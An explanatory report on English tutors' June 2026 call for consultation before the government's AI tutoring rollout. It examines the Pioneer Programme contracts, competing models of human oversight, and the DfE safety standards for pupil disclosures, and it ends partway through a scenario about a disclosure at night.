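# English tutors' call for consultation before the government's AI tutoring rollout

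## What the tutors asked for in June 2026

In January 2026 the British government announced a plan to develop AI tutoring tools for disadvantaged pupils in England's schools. In June The Tutors' Association, a professional body, called on the Department for Education (DfE) to engage with tutors before rolling the tools out widely. Kenney's *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE* reported the call in Schools Week on 18 June. Two days earlier, the first contract award notice had appeared in *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme* (2026), the scheme's entry on Find Tender, the government's procurement site. Eight suppliers, including Google and the exams company Pearson, will develop tools under the programme and test them with schools. The association's main worry was that children could use the tools without an educator taking part.

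An AI tutoring tool is software that teaches one pupil at a time. It is built on a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The pupil answers a question, and the software replies with a hint, an explanation or a harder question. The government's *EdTech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools* describes tools for Years 9 and 10 (ages 13 to 15) in English, maths, science and modern foreign languages. The tools should adapt to each pupil, give extra help when the pupil gets stuck, and identify where more practice is needed. The DfE says they could benefit up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils a year. These are mainly pupils eligible for free school meals, for whom schools receive extra money called the Pupil Premium. The DfE wants the tools available nationally by the end of 2027.

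### Who has a tutor now

The government made its case for the scheme in *450,000 disadvantaged pupils could benefit from AI tutoring tools*. It promised one-to-one support for children whose families cannot afford a private tutor. It also pointed to results in GCSEs, the exams pupils sit at 16. About one in four disadvantaged pupils get grade 5 or above in English and maths, compared with more than half of their peers.

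According to *Private Tutoring 2026* (2026), a survey for the Sutton Trust, a social mobility charity, 29% of secondary pupils in England and Wales have had a private tutor at some point, up from 18% in 2005. The share is 30% among the best-off households and 23% among the worst-off. This gap is smaller than the DfE's description of access as "deeply unequal" might suggest, which Chantler-Hicks quoted in *DfE's AI tutoring plan prompt calls for more research*. Where a pupil lives seems to matter more, since 45% of pupils in London have had a tutor, compared with 27% in the rest of England. In deprived areas, the figure is 65% for Black pupils and 10% for White pupils.

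The survey probably understates how much money affects access to tutoring. It leaves out independent schools, and it counts a pupil who had three lessons before an exam the same as one who has seen a tutor every week for years. Still, more than three quarters of the worst-off pupils have never had a private tutor. Some pupils get tutoring at school (22% of the worst-off, 19% of the best-off), but the Sutton Trust also cites 2025 polling of teachers in which 58% of schools had cut their tutoring. Without an AI tutor, many of the children the DfE has in mind would therefore probably have no tutor.

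### The association

The Tutors' Association was founded in 2013. In *Empowering Tutors, Enriching Education*, it describes itself as the non-profit membership body for the whole tuition industry, including individual tutors, tuition businesses and their suppliers. Members must sign its *Code of Practice*, and a disciplinary committee hears complaints against them.

It is unclear how many tutors the association represents. Kenney puts its membership at more than 1,500 individual tutors and 500 corporate members. On *Tuition Partners*, its page for commercial partners, the association says it represents around 50,000 of the UK's more than 250,000 tutors. That figure presumably includes everyone who works for a member company, though the association does not explain it. By Kenney's count, fewer than one in a hundred UK tutors has joined as an individual.

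Its corporate members sell human tutoring, so any rule that requires a human tutor in every AI session would also create work for them. But the association's interests are mixed. The education technology company CENTURY is also a member (*CENTURY Joins The Tutors' Association*), and the association's *Team* page lists the chief executive of TutorCruncher, a software platform for tutoring businesses, as a director.

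### The case the tutors made

John Nichols, the association's president, and Carl Morris, whom Kenney calls its vice-president, spoke for the association in her article. Morris made the central point when he said that, under the proposed model, nothing guarantees "that an educator will be in the loop" when a child uses the tool.

When asked about the role of teachers, the DfE usually points to co-design, in which teachers help a supplier shape the product before and during testing. Morris replied that this is different from having an educator take part in the learning. The distinction is sound. Good design may make misunderstandings rarer, but a teacher who advised a supplier in July on how to explain negative numbers is not there in November to notice when a pupil misreads the explanation and the software carries on.

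Although there will be a teacher in the room, Nichols said, one teacher would not have the capacity to look at every interaction in detail. His point holds even at a modest, hypothetical rate of use. If thirty pupils each get one reply a minute, the teacher has two seconds to read each reply and no time left to act on it.

Nichols also asked what happens when a child reveals a safeguarding concern to the software, and wanted proper safeguards in place for that case. Safeguarding is the duty of schools to protect children from harm, including acting when a child discloses abuse or distress. If children can type freely and in private to a tool that seems patient and friendly, sooner or later one will use it to disclose something of this kind. Kenney noted that there was little detail at the time on the safeguarding standards for the tools.

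The association was also uneasy that the scheme is aimed at disadvantaged pupils. Kenney does not give its reasons in detail, but they may be that richer families can keep paying for human tutors while poorer children get the software, and that if the software teaches badly, the children with the least other help will suffer most. On the other hand, pupils who already have a good tutor have the least to gain from an AI one, so starting the scheme with them would be safer but would have little point. Whether to start with disadvantaged pupils depends on how likely the tools are to do harm, rather than merely little good, and neither side offered evidence on that in June.

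The association also wanted the DfE to test the tools on a smaller scale before going national. The two sides were closer on this than the headline suggests, because the DfE had already said it would test the tools in schools from the summer of 2026, under teacher supervision, before any wider release. In Kenney's account, at least, the association did not say how small a trial should be or what result should stop the rollout, so it is difficult to tell whether the DfE's plan meets the request.

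Finally, Nichols and Morris argued that tutors have knowledge the DfE needs. Morris said the department is in effect trying to recreate one-to-one tuition with a chatbot, so it makes no sense to leave out the people who do this for a living. They also made the weaker claim that tutors are more likely than teachers to have used AI innovatively for educational purposes.

### Do teachers use AI mostly for paperwork?

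Morris supported the claim by saying that teachers who use AI "are largely using it for administrative tasks", which he called completely different from an AI chatbot. Alongside this, Kenney gave survey figures showing that 76% of teachers use AI. Of those, 61% use it to create resources, 41% to plan lessons and 38% for administration.

The figures come from *State of education*, an online survey run from 5 to 16 February 2026 by the National Education Union, which represents teachers and support staff. The union weighted answers from 9,408 teacher members in English state schools to match the national workforce. Kenney's account misstates the base for the 61%, 41% and 38%, which the union reports as shares of all respondents, including the 24% who use AI for none of the listed purposes. Among users alone, the shares are roughly 80%, 54% and 50%.

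Either way, the survey does not support what Morris said. Administration is the least common of the three uses. The figure is 35% among classroom teachers and 55% among school leaders, who raise the average. Teachers mostly use AI to make worksheets, slides and other materials, which is teaching work in the ordinary sense.

The evidence better supports a looser version of his claim, that teachers' common uses of AI are quite different from a pupil talking to a chatbot. Making a worksheet with AI, for example, is preparation done before the pupil arrives. The Chartered College of Teaching's *From novelty to normal*, another 2026 survey, has the same pattern: among teachers who had used AI for schoolwork, 54% used it for lesson planning, 50% for quizzes and 41% for letters to parents. But this doesn't establish that tutors have more experience of pupils talking to chatbots. The union's published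 categories do not include pupils conversing with AI in lessons, so they would not capture a teacher who had tried it, and neither survey covered tutors. The claim that tutors are ahead may well be true, but in June the only support for it was the word of the people making it.

Morris's other argument still holds because it doesn't depend on the survey. Even if none of them had ever used a chatbot, tutors would know what happens when an adult works through a problem with one child. For instance, they know how long to wait before giving a hint and what a child sounds like when pretending to understand.

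Another result from the same survey helps the association more than the one Kenney used. The National Education Union asked its members about the plan for AI tutors a week after the announcement. 14% of teachers agreed with it, 49% were opposed, and 36% took no view. These are union members' first reactions to a plan with few details, and they don't show whether the tools work. Schools may also not be ready to oversee the tools, since two thirds of teachers said that their school had no policy on pupils' use of AI, the same share as a year before.

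### What "human oversight" can mean

Nichols said it "would be irresponsible to give AI tools to children with no oversight". Few people would disagree, but "oversight" can mean arrangements with very different costs.

The strictest form of human oversight is message approval, in which a person reads each reply the software drafts and approves, edits or replaces it before the pupil sees it. In classroom supervision, a teacher walks around the room while pupils use the tool, answering questions and looking at some screens, but does not read every exchange. In later review, staff read transcripts or summaries, or respond to automatic alerts from the software, after the pupil has finished. Action Tutoring (2026), a volunteer tutoring charity planning its own AI tool, mentions "screening" and post-session review among its options. It also intends to keep a human presence as the link to pupils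 and teachers.

A pupil might type, halfway through a maths exercise, that she is afraid to go home. Under message approval, an adult reads the AI's draft answer before she does and can take over the conversation immediately. A supervising teacher might see that she is upset, or might be at the other end of the room. With later review, help depends on the alert and on when somebody reads it, which could be five minutes later or on Monday morning.

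In a more mundane case, the software might give a muddled explanation of ratio. The person approving messages should catch it if they are paying attention and know the subject. A supervising teacher will probably hear of it only if the pupil raises a hand, which confused pupils often don't do. Later review could reveal that forty pupils got the same explanation, which no single classroom teacher would discover, but by then all forty will have learned it.

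The association did not say which of these it wanted. Morris asked for an educator in the loop while the child is using the tool, so later review alone would not be enough. Nichols's point about capacity counts against relying on one teacher per class. Together, these remarks point towards message approval, or at least one adult for a handful of pupils, but neither man said so explicitly.

It matters because strict oversight takes up adults' time, which is scarce. If one adult could approve messages for five pupils at once, and each of the 450,000 pupils used a tool for an hour a week, schools would need 90,000 hours of adult time every week. That might be worth the money, and it would still be much cheaper than a tutor for each child, but it is a different scheme from the one the DfE announced.

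The question hardly comes up with some uses of AI. NSSA's *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith*, a brief from a tutoring research group at Stanford University, distinguishes tools that teach the student from tools that support the educator, for example by suggesting what a human tutor could try next or by flagging a struggling student so that a coach can step in. With the second type, the tutor stays in the session throughout.

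### The government's case

Kenney asked the DfE for comment, but her article includes no reply to the tutors. Instead, it includes what Susan Acland-Hood, the DfE's permanent secretary (its most senior civil servant), told MPs in evidence the day before, on 17 June. She was not answering the association. The article leaves out the question she was asked, so it is worth reading alongside the transcript in the House of Commons Education Committee's *The work of the Department for Education* (2026).

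Helen Hayes, who chairs the committee, raised a question close to the tutors' own. She said that organisations that deliver tutoring attribute much of its benefit to the pupil's relationship with the tutor. She asked if the DfE had explored whether a machine could provide what a person does by taking a particular interest in a child, especially for some of the most disadvantaged pupils.

Acland-Hood said the evidence for one-to-one tutoring is strong when it accompanies good classroom teaching and fits in well with it. She conceded that some of that evidence is about the sense that someone is taking an interest in your work. She said the DfE was testing AI tutoring tools to complement teacher-led lessons, not because it expected "a bunch of robots" to replace education, and that human connection remained "spectacularly important". She expected the tools to be used outside the classroom, for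 example to help with homework, rather than by rows of pupils at screens in lessons.

She described the evidence for AI tutors, and for AI that supports human tutors, as early but "quite promising". She said the DfE would evaluate the products carefully and would not keep using any that did not work, "because that would be silly".

This is a reasonable answer to the fear that software will replace teachers, but it adds to the tutors' concern about supervision. Nichols had worried that a single teacher would have too many exchanges to follow. If pupils mainly use the tools for homework, no teacher will be present, and classroom supervision is no longer a possible safeguard. That leaves message approval, which would need staff in the evenings, and later review. The DfE has also promised to test the tools under teacher supervision, so the trial conditions would differ from the eventual use.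 A pupil who behaves sensibly with a teacher nearby may behave differently at home, and the software may respond differently as a result.

Earlier in the session, Acland-Hood told the House of Commons Education Committee that AI products change quickly, and that a school may be using something quite different from what somebody tested a few months before. She offered this as a reason for the DfE to work more closely with companies and schools than it normally would. It also weakens the association's case for smaller trials, because a small trial is less of a safeguard if the product has changed by the time of the national launch. That applies to the DfE's own evaluation as much as to any the tutors might prefer. But it supports the association's position too, because the less a past trial can guarantee, the stronger the case for having someone watch what the software is doing now.

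The DfE also relies on its safety standards for generative AI products in schools. Acland-Hood said these cover children's cognitive, emotional and social development as well as protection from dangerous strangers. Bridget Phillipson, the education secretary, told the same session that she wanted to avoid "cognitive offloading", where pupils let the software do the thinking for them. Neither said whether an adult would be present, or reading along, when a pupil used an AI tutor.

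### How much the tutors were asking for

The tutors asked the DfE to engage with them urgently, before a wide rollout. This was a mild request given the sharp language about doing "more harm than good". The association did not call for a ban or a halt, or demand a formal public consultation, in which a department publishes its proposals, invites responses by a deadline and then replies to them. Nichols said that many tutors use AI themselves and that it has a place in education, and he offered the association's help in developing the tools. Morris saw "real potential" in them with proper oversight.

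The DfE could do that without changing its policy. In *Teaching Methods*, a written answer to Parliament on 5 February (Bailey, 2026), the junior education minister Olivia Bailey had promised that "educators from across the country" would have opportunities to help create and test the tools. She did not mention tutors, but "educators" is broad enough to include them. Involving tutors in this way would meet their request to be heard. It would not by itself meet Morris's main objection, because tutors who advise on a product, like teachers who do, would not be present in the pupil's session.

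Neither side appears to have published anything further on the request since June. Kenney (2026) reported in *Five board members resign from tutors' membership group* that five of the association's directors resigned together in September. One of them, Holly Goodwin, was also listed as its head of safeguarding. The five directors described their resignations as individual decisions and declined to comment further, so there is no basis for connecting them with the argument over AI.

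## What the official documents say about the programme

The government had already chosen its suppliers when the tutors' request appeared in print, but the request may not have come too late. The contracts pay for research and early development, and the government would have to run a separate procurement to supply finished tools to schools. Whether an adult must take part in a pupil's session was an open question in June, and nothing the government has published since seems to have settled it.

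### From the announcement to the call for bids

The DfE and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) announced the plan on 26 January. Teachers and companies would start creating the tools in the summer term, trials in secondary schools would follow later in the year, and schools would have the tools by the end of 2027.

The figure of 450,000 pupils comes from this announcement, *450,000 disadvantaged pupils could benefit from AI tutoring tools*, in which the DfE counted children on free school meals in Years 9 to 11 (ages 13 to 16). The Independent's *AI tutoring to be introduced across UK schools* gave the same age range. By April the government had narrowed the tools to Years 9 and 10 but kept the number. In July the Incubator for AI (i.AI), the government team that runs the programme with the DfE, applied all 450,000 to Years 9 and 10 on its project page, *AI Classroom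 Tutors*. Both age ranges are official, but the narrower one is current. Nobody seems to have recalculated the figure, although if three year groups contain 450,000 eligible pupils, two contain roughly 300,000. For either age range, the figure is the number of pupils who could use a tool, not a forecast of how many will.

On 13 February, the Department for Education (DfE) published *AI Tutoring Tools for Education* (2026), a notice inviting potential suppliers to an online meeting of up to two hours. The DfE wanted their views on obstacles to building safe tools, safeguarding expectations, gathering evidence, and spreading the tools nationally. Four months later, tutors asked to be heard on much the same subjects. Talking to possible sellers before a purchase is normal, and the DfE marked the exercise as suitable for small firms and charities. A tutoring organisation that saw itself as a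 software supplier could therefore have signed up, but an ordinary tutor would have had little reason to look for the notice.

DSIT, rather than the DfE, then ran the competition, which opened in mid-April. Officials invited selected companies, and others could register an interest until noon on 5 May. Under the tender notice on Find a Tender, bidders needed a fairly mature product that secondary-age pupils were already using, and three or four partner schools in England. The schools had to have at least 500 pupils in Years 9 and 10 between them, and at least three needed an above-average share of pupils eligible for free school meals (more than 25.7%).

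The eight suppliers would work with 24 to 32 schools in total. The minimum of 4,000 pupils in the two year groups is less than 1% of the 450,000. So the programme begins on a small scale, as the association wanted. From September 2026, however, suppliers could work with more schools. DSIT set no limit on this expansion in the notice and named no result that would halt it.

The first schools are unlikely to be typical. DSIT required an adequate inspection record and ruled out schools with unresolved safeguarding problems that involve the DfE. These are sensible precautions when children are trying new software, but a tool may do better in a well-run school than in one short of staff and working computers. DSIT seems to have recognised this, since it said the additional schools would include some in poorer areas and some with less technology.

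### Three sums of money

Each of the eight contracts is worth £300,000, or £360,000 with value added tax (VAT). Together they are worth £2.4 million without VAT and £2.88 million with it, the figure Kenney reported in June. In February the DfE had expected to spend £1.5 million without VAT, so the budget grew by more than half before the competition opened.

Some press reports gave a figure nearly ten times the tutoring programme's actual funding. Starkey (2026), in *AI teachers set to be rolled out in British classrooms*, wrote of a £23 million initiative that could bring AI tutoring systems into secondary schools. That money is for the EdTech Testbed programme, in which more than 1,000 schools and colleges will test many kinds of AI and assistive technology, partly to reduce teachers' workload. The April call for bids, *EdTech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools*,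 listed the testbed separately, as part of the government's wider investment in education technology.

However, i.AI plans to use the Testbeds for some of its trials of the tutoring tools. The Education Endowment Foundation's *New partnership with the Department for Education to build the evidence base* announced that the foundation, a charity that funds trials of teaching methods, will help deliver the Testbeds. This could give the tools a more independent test than the Pioneer Programme does on its own. Under the April call, the suppliers, who all have products to sell, will themselves report on the effects on pupils and teachers at the end of the pilot. It is not clear how many of the eight tools will go through a Testbed trial.

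Nor could £2.4 million pay for a national service. Divided among 450,000 pupils, it comes to a little over £5 each.

### What the contracts buy

Under the contracts, suppliers are to do research, help design a common standard for AI tutoring tools, and begin developing tools that meet it. In its notice on Find a Tender, DSIT wrote that the contracts' outputs "do not include the provision of AI Tutoring Tools", which the government would buy through other procedures.

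The Procurement Act 2023, which governs public purchasing, exempts certain research and development contracts. DSIT relied on that exemption to use an informal procedure and to omit from its notices some information that the regulations normally require. That seems reasonable for experimental work, where nobody can specify the finished product in advance, but it gives outsiders less information to examine.

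A standard here means roughly a description of what a good tool should do, which any company could build to. It may matter more than any of the eight prototypes. If it required that an adult be able to watch a live session and step in, companies outside the programme would have a reason to build that feature too, especially if a later contract made the standard compulsory. A company could fully meet a standard that covered only the curriculum, accuracy and reports to teachers without having an educator supervise sessions.

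DSIT's reasons for wanting a standard give the tutors some support. It described the AI tutoring tools on the market as "limited in quantity, scope and evidence base", with few able to provide full tutoring, and complained that little of the research behind them is public. The government did not claim in its procurement papers that it had a proven product ready to hand out. DSIT's assessment is more guarded than that of Acland-Hood, who told MPs in June that the evidence was "quite promising", though both can be true if a few products have good results and most have none.

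DSIT and i.AI own the standard and the information that schools and other participants share with the suppliers. Each supplier owns the intellectual property it creates for its own prototype, and DSIT does not plan to share that intellectual property widely. The programme's stated aims include helping the tools become commercial products.

Other companies can learn from the work through the Reading Room, a collection of documents in the DfE's online AI Content Store, which is meant to save them from paying for the same research. If one supplier's partner schools found, for example, that pupils skip any hint longer than two sentences, a rival could read about it there, but the supplier's code for shortening its hints would remain private.

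A tutoring business developing its own software would presumably count as part of the "wider market" for which DSIT set up the Reading Room, but it is less clear that an individual tutor or a parent would. DSIT describes how findings will reach other organisations, but not how those organisations can reply. It promises insights, standards and quality expectations, but does not explicitly promise to publish how each named product performed. Findings on a product that failed would be among the most useful for a tutor worried about harm.

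### Google leaves and PA Consulting joins

The first award notice, on 16 June, named eight companies: Google, Pearson, Eedi, ElevenLabs, Flint, Learn Anything Education, Medly AI and Zero Gravity. Nine days later, Computer Weekly's *Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners* named only the six UK-based suppliers, leaving out Google and Flint, although there were still eight contracts. The confusion probably began with the government's publicity. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, spoke of "the six organisations we are backing today" and stressed that they were British. Computer Weekly also reported that Pearson is working with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. The list of suppliers does not mention this.

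Computer Weekly and The Independent both described the tools as being for schools across the UK. However, the programme is for England, and partner schools must be located there.

In July, Kenney (2026) reported in *Google no longer helping government develop AI tutoring tools for schools* that PA Consulting had replaced Google on the list of suppliers. The other seven suppliers remained. The change seems to date from 2 July, when Find a Tender published a termination notice and, nine minutes later, a new version of the award notice.

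The government would not discuss the negotiations, but said that "it would not be right to offer one supplier different, more preferable terms", and that when it cannot agree terms it moves to the next suitable supplier. This suggests that Google wanted terms the others did not have. The government did not say so, and Google did not answer Kenney's repeated questions, so there is no public account of what they disagreed about. DSIT had said since April that the contracts would be identical, which made it difficult to make an exception.

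The episode is relevant to the tutors' case because the government apparently let the largest technology company on its list go rather than give in to it, even though it wants AI tutors quickly. If it decided to require an educator in every session, it could presumably hold suppliers to that too and accept that some would leave, but so far it has not asked this of them.

### Which department is responsible?

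Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, dissolved DSIT, one of the programme's two parent departments, in the week of 20 July, less than three weeks after the contracts were in place. A government fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, sets out how DSIT's work was divided. Science went to a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The Government Digital Service, which builds and runs online public services, went to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector went to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of government.

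Kenney reported that it was unclear whether the DfE would take over the programme completely or share it with the new business department. According to the government's page *Incubator for Artificial Intelligence*, i.AI has been part of the Government Digital Service since January 2025. Computer Weekly's *Will digital government recover from DSIT breakup?* describes an internal document under which that service and its product teams move to the culture department. If i.AI moved with them, its staff now answer to a department that Kenney did not mention as one that might run the programme.

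The responsible minister is just as hard to identify. Government Technology's *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government* reported that Kanishka Narayan became minister for AI, with a post split between the Cabinet Office and the business department. Dunlop pointed out that neither department houses i.AI in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment for the Institute for Government, a think tank. Ian Murray might be a better guess. He launched the April call for bids as minister for digital government, and Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed* places him at the culture department, whose responsibilities include digital transformation. But this is an inference from how departments' responsibilities are divided, as the fact sheet does not mention AI tutoring. A tool for state schools arguably counts as public sector AI and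 so belongs to the Cabinet Office.

DSIT was the buyer and was to own the standard jointly with i.AI, so another department now has to decide what the standard contains. Only the DfE has been involved throughout. It hosts the Reading Room, runs the Testbeds and sets the safety standards that the tools must meet. It therefore made sense for the tutors to write to the DfE in June, even though a different department was awarding the contracts.

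### Where pupils would use the tools

Officials have given three accounts of where pupils will use the tools, and each leaves room for different kinds of oversight.

| Account | Where pupils use the tool | Oversight that would be possible |
|---|---|---|
| April call for bids, on the tests (*EdTech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools*) | In schools, "under teacher supervision" | Classroom supervision and later review; message approval if schools had extra adults |
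| Acland-Hood to MPs in June (Kenney) | Outside the classroom, for example for homework | Later review; message approval only with staff on duty when pupils do homework |
| i.AI in July (*AI Classroom Tutors*) | "Both inside and outside of the classroom" | Classroom supervision in lessons; mainly later review elsewhere |

The accounts don't necessarily contradict each other. The April call was about the tests, Acland-Hood was describing what the DfE expects in the end, and i.AI wants to explore both settings. The officials would probably reconcile them this way.

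Supervised tests would reveal little about how pupils use the tools alone at home. Some of the tests could be held in after-school homework clubs, where pupils work on their own with a member of staff in the room. This would be closer to home use than a lesson is, but it still wouldn't show what pupils do alone at home in the evening.

According to both the April call and i.AI's page, the tools should show teachers afterwards how pupils are progressing, where they are struggling and what they have not understood. This allows only a limited later review, because it covers the pupil's learning rather than the conversation. A teacher could learn from such a report that a girl is weak on fractions without finding out that the software had explained fractions badly, or that she had typed something worrying. Teachers might also get transcripts or alerts, but the documents do not promise them. i.AI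 also wants to test ways of sharing "privacy-preserving insights". Depending on how it does this, pupils could gain some privacy and the adults responsible for them could see less.

None of the three accounts mentions message approval. It would be expensive nationally but affordable in a pilot. If one supplier had 500 pupils, each using the tool for an hour a week over 30 weeks, and one adult could approve messages for five pupils at a time, approval would take 3,000 hours of adult time. At £25 an hour, that would cost £75,000, a quarter of the supplier's contract. These figures are invented, and suppliers may have planned to spend the money on other things. Still, the estimate suggests that the government could compare message approval with classroom supervision before deciding that it cannot pay for message approval, the stricter of the two. Tutors would be obvious people to hire.

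In July, Kenney wrote that there was still little detail on how much teachers would have to supervise the tools, or even on whether the tools would be chatbots.

### Who has a part in the design

Teachers appear in almost every official document. They are to design the tools with the companies and test them in the partner schools. Hundreds of them are also to help i.AI write example classroom exchanges for its benchmarks (standard tests of how well an AI model performs). i.AI has also set up a taskforce of experts in teaching, safety and AI from inside and outside government. In her written answer on 5 February, Bailey promised roles for "educators, experts and developers". Parents have a smaller role. Suppliers need parents' permission before using a child's work to train an AI model, and the government hopes the benchmarks will reassure parents.

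The official documents give tutors no role of their own in the programme. The tender notice on Find a Tender comes closest, because in it DSIT accepted products already used in "a school or tutoring context". A company could therefore qualify because tutors had used its software with their pupils, and then develop the next version with schoolteachers alone. Companies could also bid as a consortium, and a tutoring organisation might have supplied the strong expertise in teaching that a bidder from the AI industry had to show. But a tutor who wanted to take part would have had to find a company willing to include them.

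The government may have started with teachers simply because the tools have to follow the national curriculum and fit in with lessons, and teachers know both better than most tutors do. That does not answer Morris's objection to leaving out the people who already give one-to-one tuition.

The tutors' complaint is narrower than one made by Ben Williamson, an education researcher who has studied three years of English policy on AI tutors. Downes (2026), in *Prototype testing, scaling, and standardizing AI tutors in schools*, summarises Williamson's article as saying that the government has moved in a straight line from prototype to pilot to a standard model for the whole country. Williamson objects that this leaves little room to treat AI in schools as a contested matter that needs wider democratic debate. On this view, inviting tutors to help with the design would not be enough, because they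 would be discussing how to build AI tutors after ministers had decided that schools should have them. The government could answer that it is running a pilot to find out whether to go ahead, and Acland-Hood did tell MPs that the DfE would drop tools that did not work. The strength of that answer depends on whether ministers would accept a disappointing result after announcing a national launch date.

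### The position in December 2026

As of early December, the government does not appear to have published any results from the school tests, named a lead department or minister for the programme, or changed the 2027 date. The tests probably started later than "this summer" suggests. The notice with the contract details came out on 3 July, shortly before most English schools broke up for summer, and i.AI still described the work with schools in the future tense that month.

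i.AI described a programme of work for "the coming year", which would end around the summer of 2027. The DfE had originally estimated that the contracts might run until May 2028, but that was in February, before DSIT took over the competition. In a written answer on 23 February, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Schools* (2026), Bailey promised that the government would test and evaluate every tool for safety, quality and effectiveness before making it available to schools.

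The government has said little about how schools would then get the tools. Computer Weekly reported that they would be free to pupils. The government could pay the suppliers through a national contract, or schools could pay, since Bailey said in February that evidence from the trials would help them "make informed choices". Under a national contract, a single specification could require an educator in every session. If schools bought their own tools, tutors would have to get that requirement into the common standard or persuade headteachers one by one.

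The government would have very little time to award a national contract. In 2026 it took four months from its first meeting with suppliers to make the awards, even though the procedure was informal and covered only eight small contracts. If the pilots end in July 2027 and the next competition is equally fast, the awards would come in November, a few weeks before schools are supposed to have the tools. To meet that deadline, the government would probably have to draft the specification before the pilots finish, so tutors who want it to require an educator in the session would need to make their case by the middle of 2027.

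## What the safety rules require when a pupil uses an AI tutor

Every tool in the Pioneer Programme must meet the product safety standards in *Generative AI*, guidance that the Department for Education (DfE) last updated in January 2026. The standards address much of what worried the tutors about safeguarding. A tool should recognise when a child may be disclosing abuse and alert the school. However, no rule requires anyone at the school to be there to read an alert that arrives in the evening, when pupils do their homework.

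### What a tool should do

The DfE wrote the standards mainly for suppliers. They are guidance rather than law, so a company outside the programme could ignore them. But it might lose customers, because the DfE's training page for school staff, *Safe use of generative AI in education module 3* (2025), tells staff always to follow the standards. The April call for bids, *EdTech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools*, makes the standards compulsory for the eight suppliers in the programme.

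Some of the standards overlap with binding law, mainly on data protection. The Online Safety Act, which requires online services to protect children from harmful content, may not apply. The Department for Education says the Act covers generative AI services that let users share content with each other or that search live websites, and a self-contained maths tutor may do neither.

| Standard | Who has to meet it | Does a person have to act? | How soon? |
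|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering harmful content | Supplier | No, the software blocks it | At once |
| Alerts about harmful content and disclosures | Supplier, using contact details from the school | The standards set no duty to read or answer an alert | "Within an agreed timescale" for high-risk alerts |
| Response to distress | Supplier | The software replies, and can flag the pupil to the school | No time set |
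| Emotional dependence | Supplier | A teacher or administrator must unlock the tool after a pupil reaches a hard time limit | No time set |
| Protecting thinking and effort | Supplier | Teachers receive reports | No time set |
| Data protection | Supplier and school, partly by law | Yes, for example to assess the risks of using pupils' data | During development and for as long as the tool is in use |
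| Testing | Supplier | Yes, the supplier's own testers | Before each new version |

The filtering should be as strong on a pupil's own phone as on a school laptop, provided the pupil logs in with a school account. This matters for homework because a school's own filters usually work only on its network.

The Department for Education expects the tool to monitor pupils by recording what they type and what it replies. The school enters the contact details of its designated safeguarding lead, the senior member of staff responsible for child protection, and the supplier confirms them before switching the tool on. The safety standards go further on monitoring than the procurement papers, which promised teachers only reports on learning.

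Under the safety rules, the software should tell a pupil in real time if it blocks their message. High-risk alerts go to the safeguarding lead "within an agreed timescale", but the DfE doesn't suggest a figure. Presumably the supplier and the school agree on one. The timescale limits how long the supplier may take to send an alert, not how long the school may take to respond.

Under the standards on emotional dependence, a tool should not say "I think" or have a name or face that suggests a person, except in a short role play, such as practising French. It should not tell a pupil "You can trust me". It should have time limits and alert the safeguarding lead to worrying patterns, such as a pupil who keeps confiding in it or will not end a session. Class teachers should learn how much personal information a pupil shares with the software, but not what the pupil wrote.

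To protect pupils' thinking, the tool should start with hints and show a full solution only after a genuine attempt. It should also report how often pupils try to avoid the work, for instance by pasting in an answer. These rules directly address Phillipson's worry about cognitive offloading, but they may be too rigid. The tool also should not show complete worked examples by default, and a pupil who has never seen a pair of simultaneous equations may need to watch someone solve them first. The DfE allows exceptions "in specific cases", so how rigid the rules are in practice depends largely on how suppliers interpret that phrase.

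Suppliers need a lawful basis for collecting pupils' data, a privacy notice that children can understand, and a formal assessment of the risks. They should store only the minimum needed for monitoring and safeguarding, though a tool that logs every exchange will hold a lot of information about a child. The DfE addresses this by letting only authorised staff see the data and forbidding other uses. In April the government also promised in *EdTech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools* not to share identifiable pupil data publicly.

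On paper, the standards address Acland-Hood's point that AI products change quickly, since suppliers should test each new version before releasing it. But suppliers do this testing themselves, and the DfE sets no pass mark, such as the share of disclosures a tool must catch. People are still working out what some of the standards mean in practice. The University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions* invites imagined examples of products and conversations, which the university will use with the DfE to illustrate these standards.

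### What the school has to do

Schools have their own duties under the Department for Education's *Keeping children safe in education* (2015), which the department revises every year. The current edition came into force on 1 September 2026. It is statutory guidance, so schools must have regard to it and need a good reason to depart from it. All staff must read its first part and follow their school's safeguarding procedures.

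Governors must make sure that the school has suitable filtering and monitoring, and that senior staff review it at least once a year. However, in the online safety chapter of the Department for Education's *KCSIE 2026* (2026), these duties concern the risks from "the school or college's IT system". A child's own phone on the family's wifi is not part of that system, so a pupil using an AI tutor there depends on the product's own filter, which is the supplier's responsibility.

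Schools also have some responsibility for choosing the product, so a headteacher can't assume that the supplier has dealt with every risk. Under the DfE's 2026 filtering and monitoring standards, schools introducing generative AI tools should refer to the product safety standards when assessing the risks. Smoothwall, which sells filtering software, quotes this guidance on its page *The 2026 DfE Filtering and Monitoring Standards*.

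A school also cannot hand over its responsibility for safeguarding. The Department for Education (DfE) confirmed this in July in its *Keeping children safe in education 2026 Government consultation response* (2026), when it discussed adults in schools who work for outside employers. It did not mention software suppliers, but it would be odd if a school were responsible for safeguarding when it used an agency tutor but not when it used a chatbot. Some respondents were worried about AI being used as a substitute for pastoral support, and the DfE referred them to its product safety standards and its policy paper on AI.

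The safeguarding lead would deal with a disclosure. Deputies can do much of the work, but the lead keeps the final responsibility, according to Gresham's *Role of the Designated Safeguarding Lead Whole School* (2025), a school's copy of the 2025 guidance. The lead or a deputy should always be available to staff during school hours in term time.

### A disclosure at nine in the evening

Suppose a Year 9 girl is using an AI tutor for her maths homework, on her own phone at 9pm, and types that her mother's boyfriend has been hitting her.

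The tool first has to detect that a pupil may be at risk. A plain statement is easy to recognise, but "I hate it when he's here" is much harder. If the tool misses it, probably no adult will find out, because nobody is reading the conversation as it happens.

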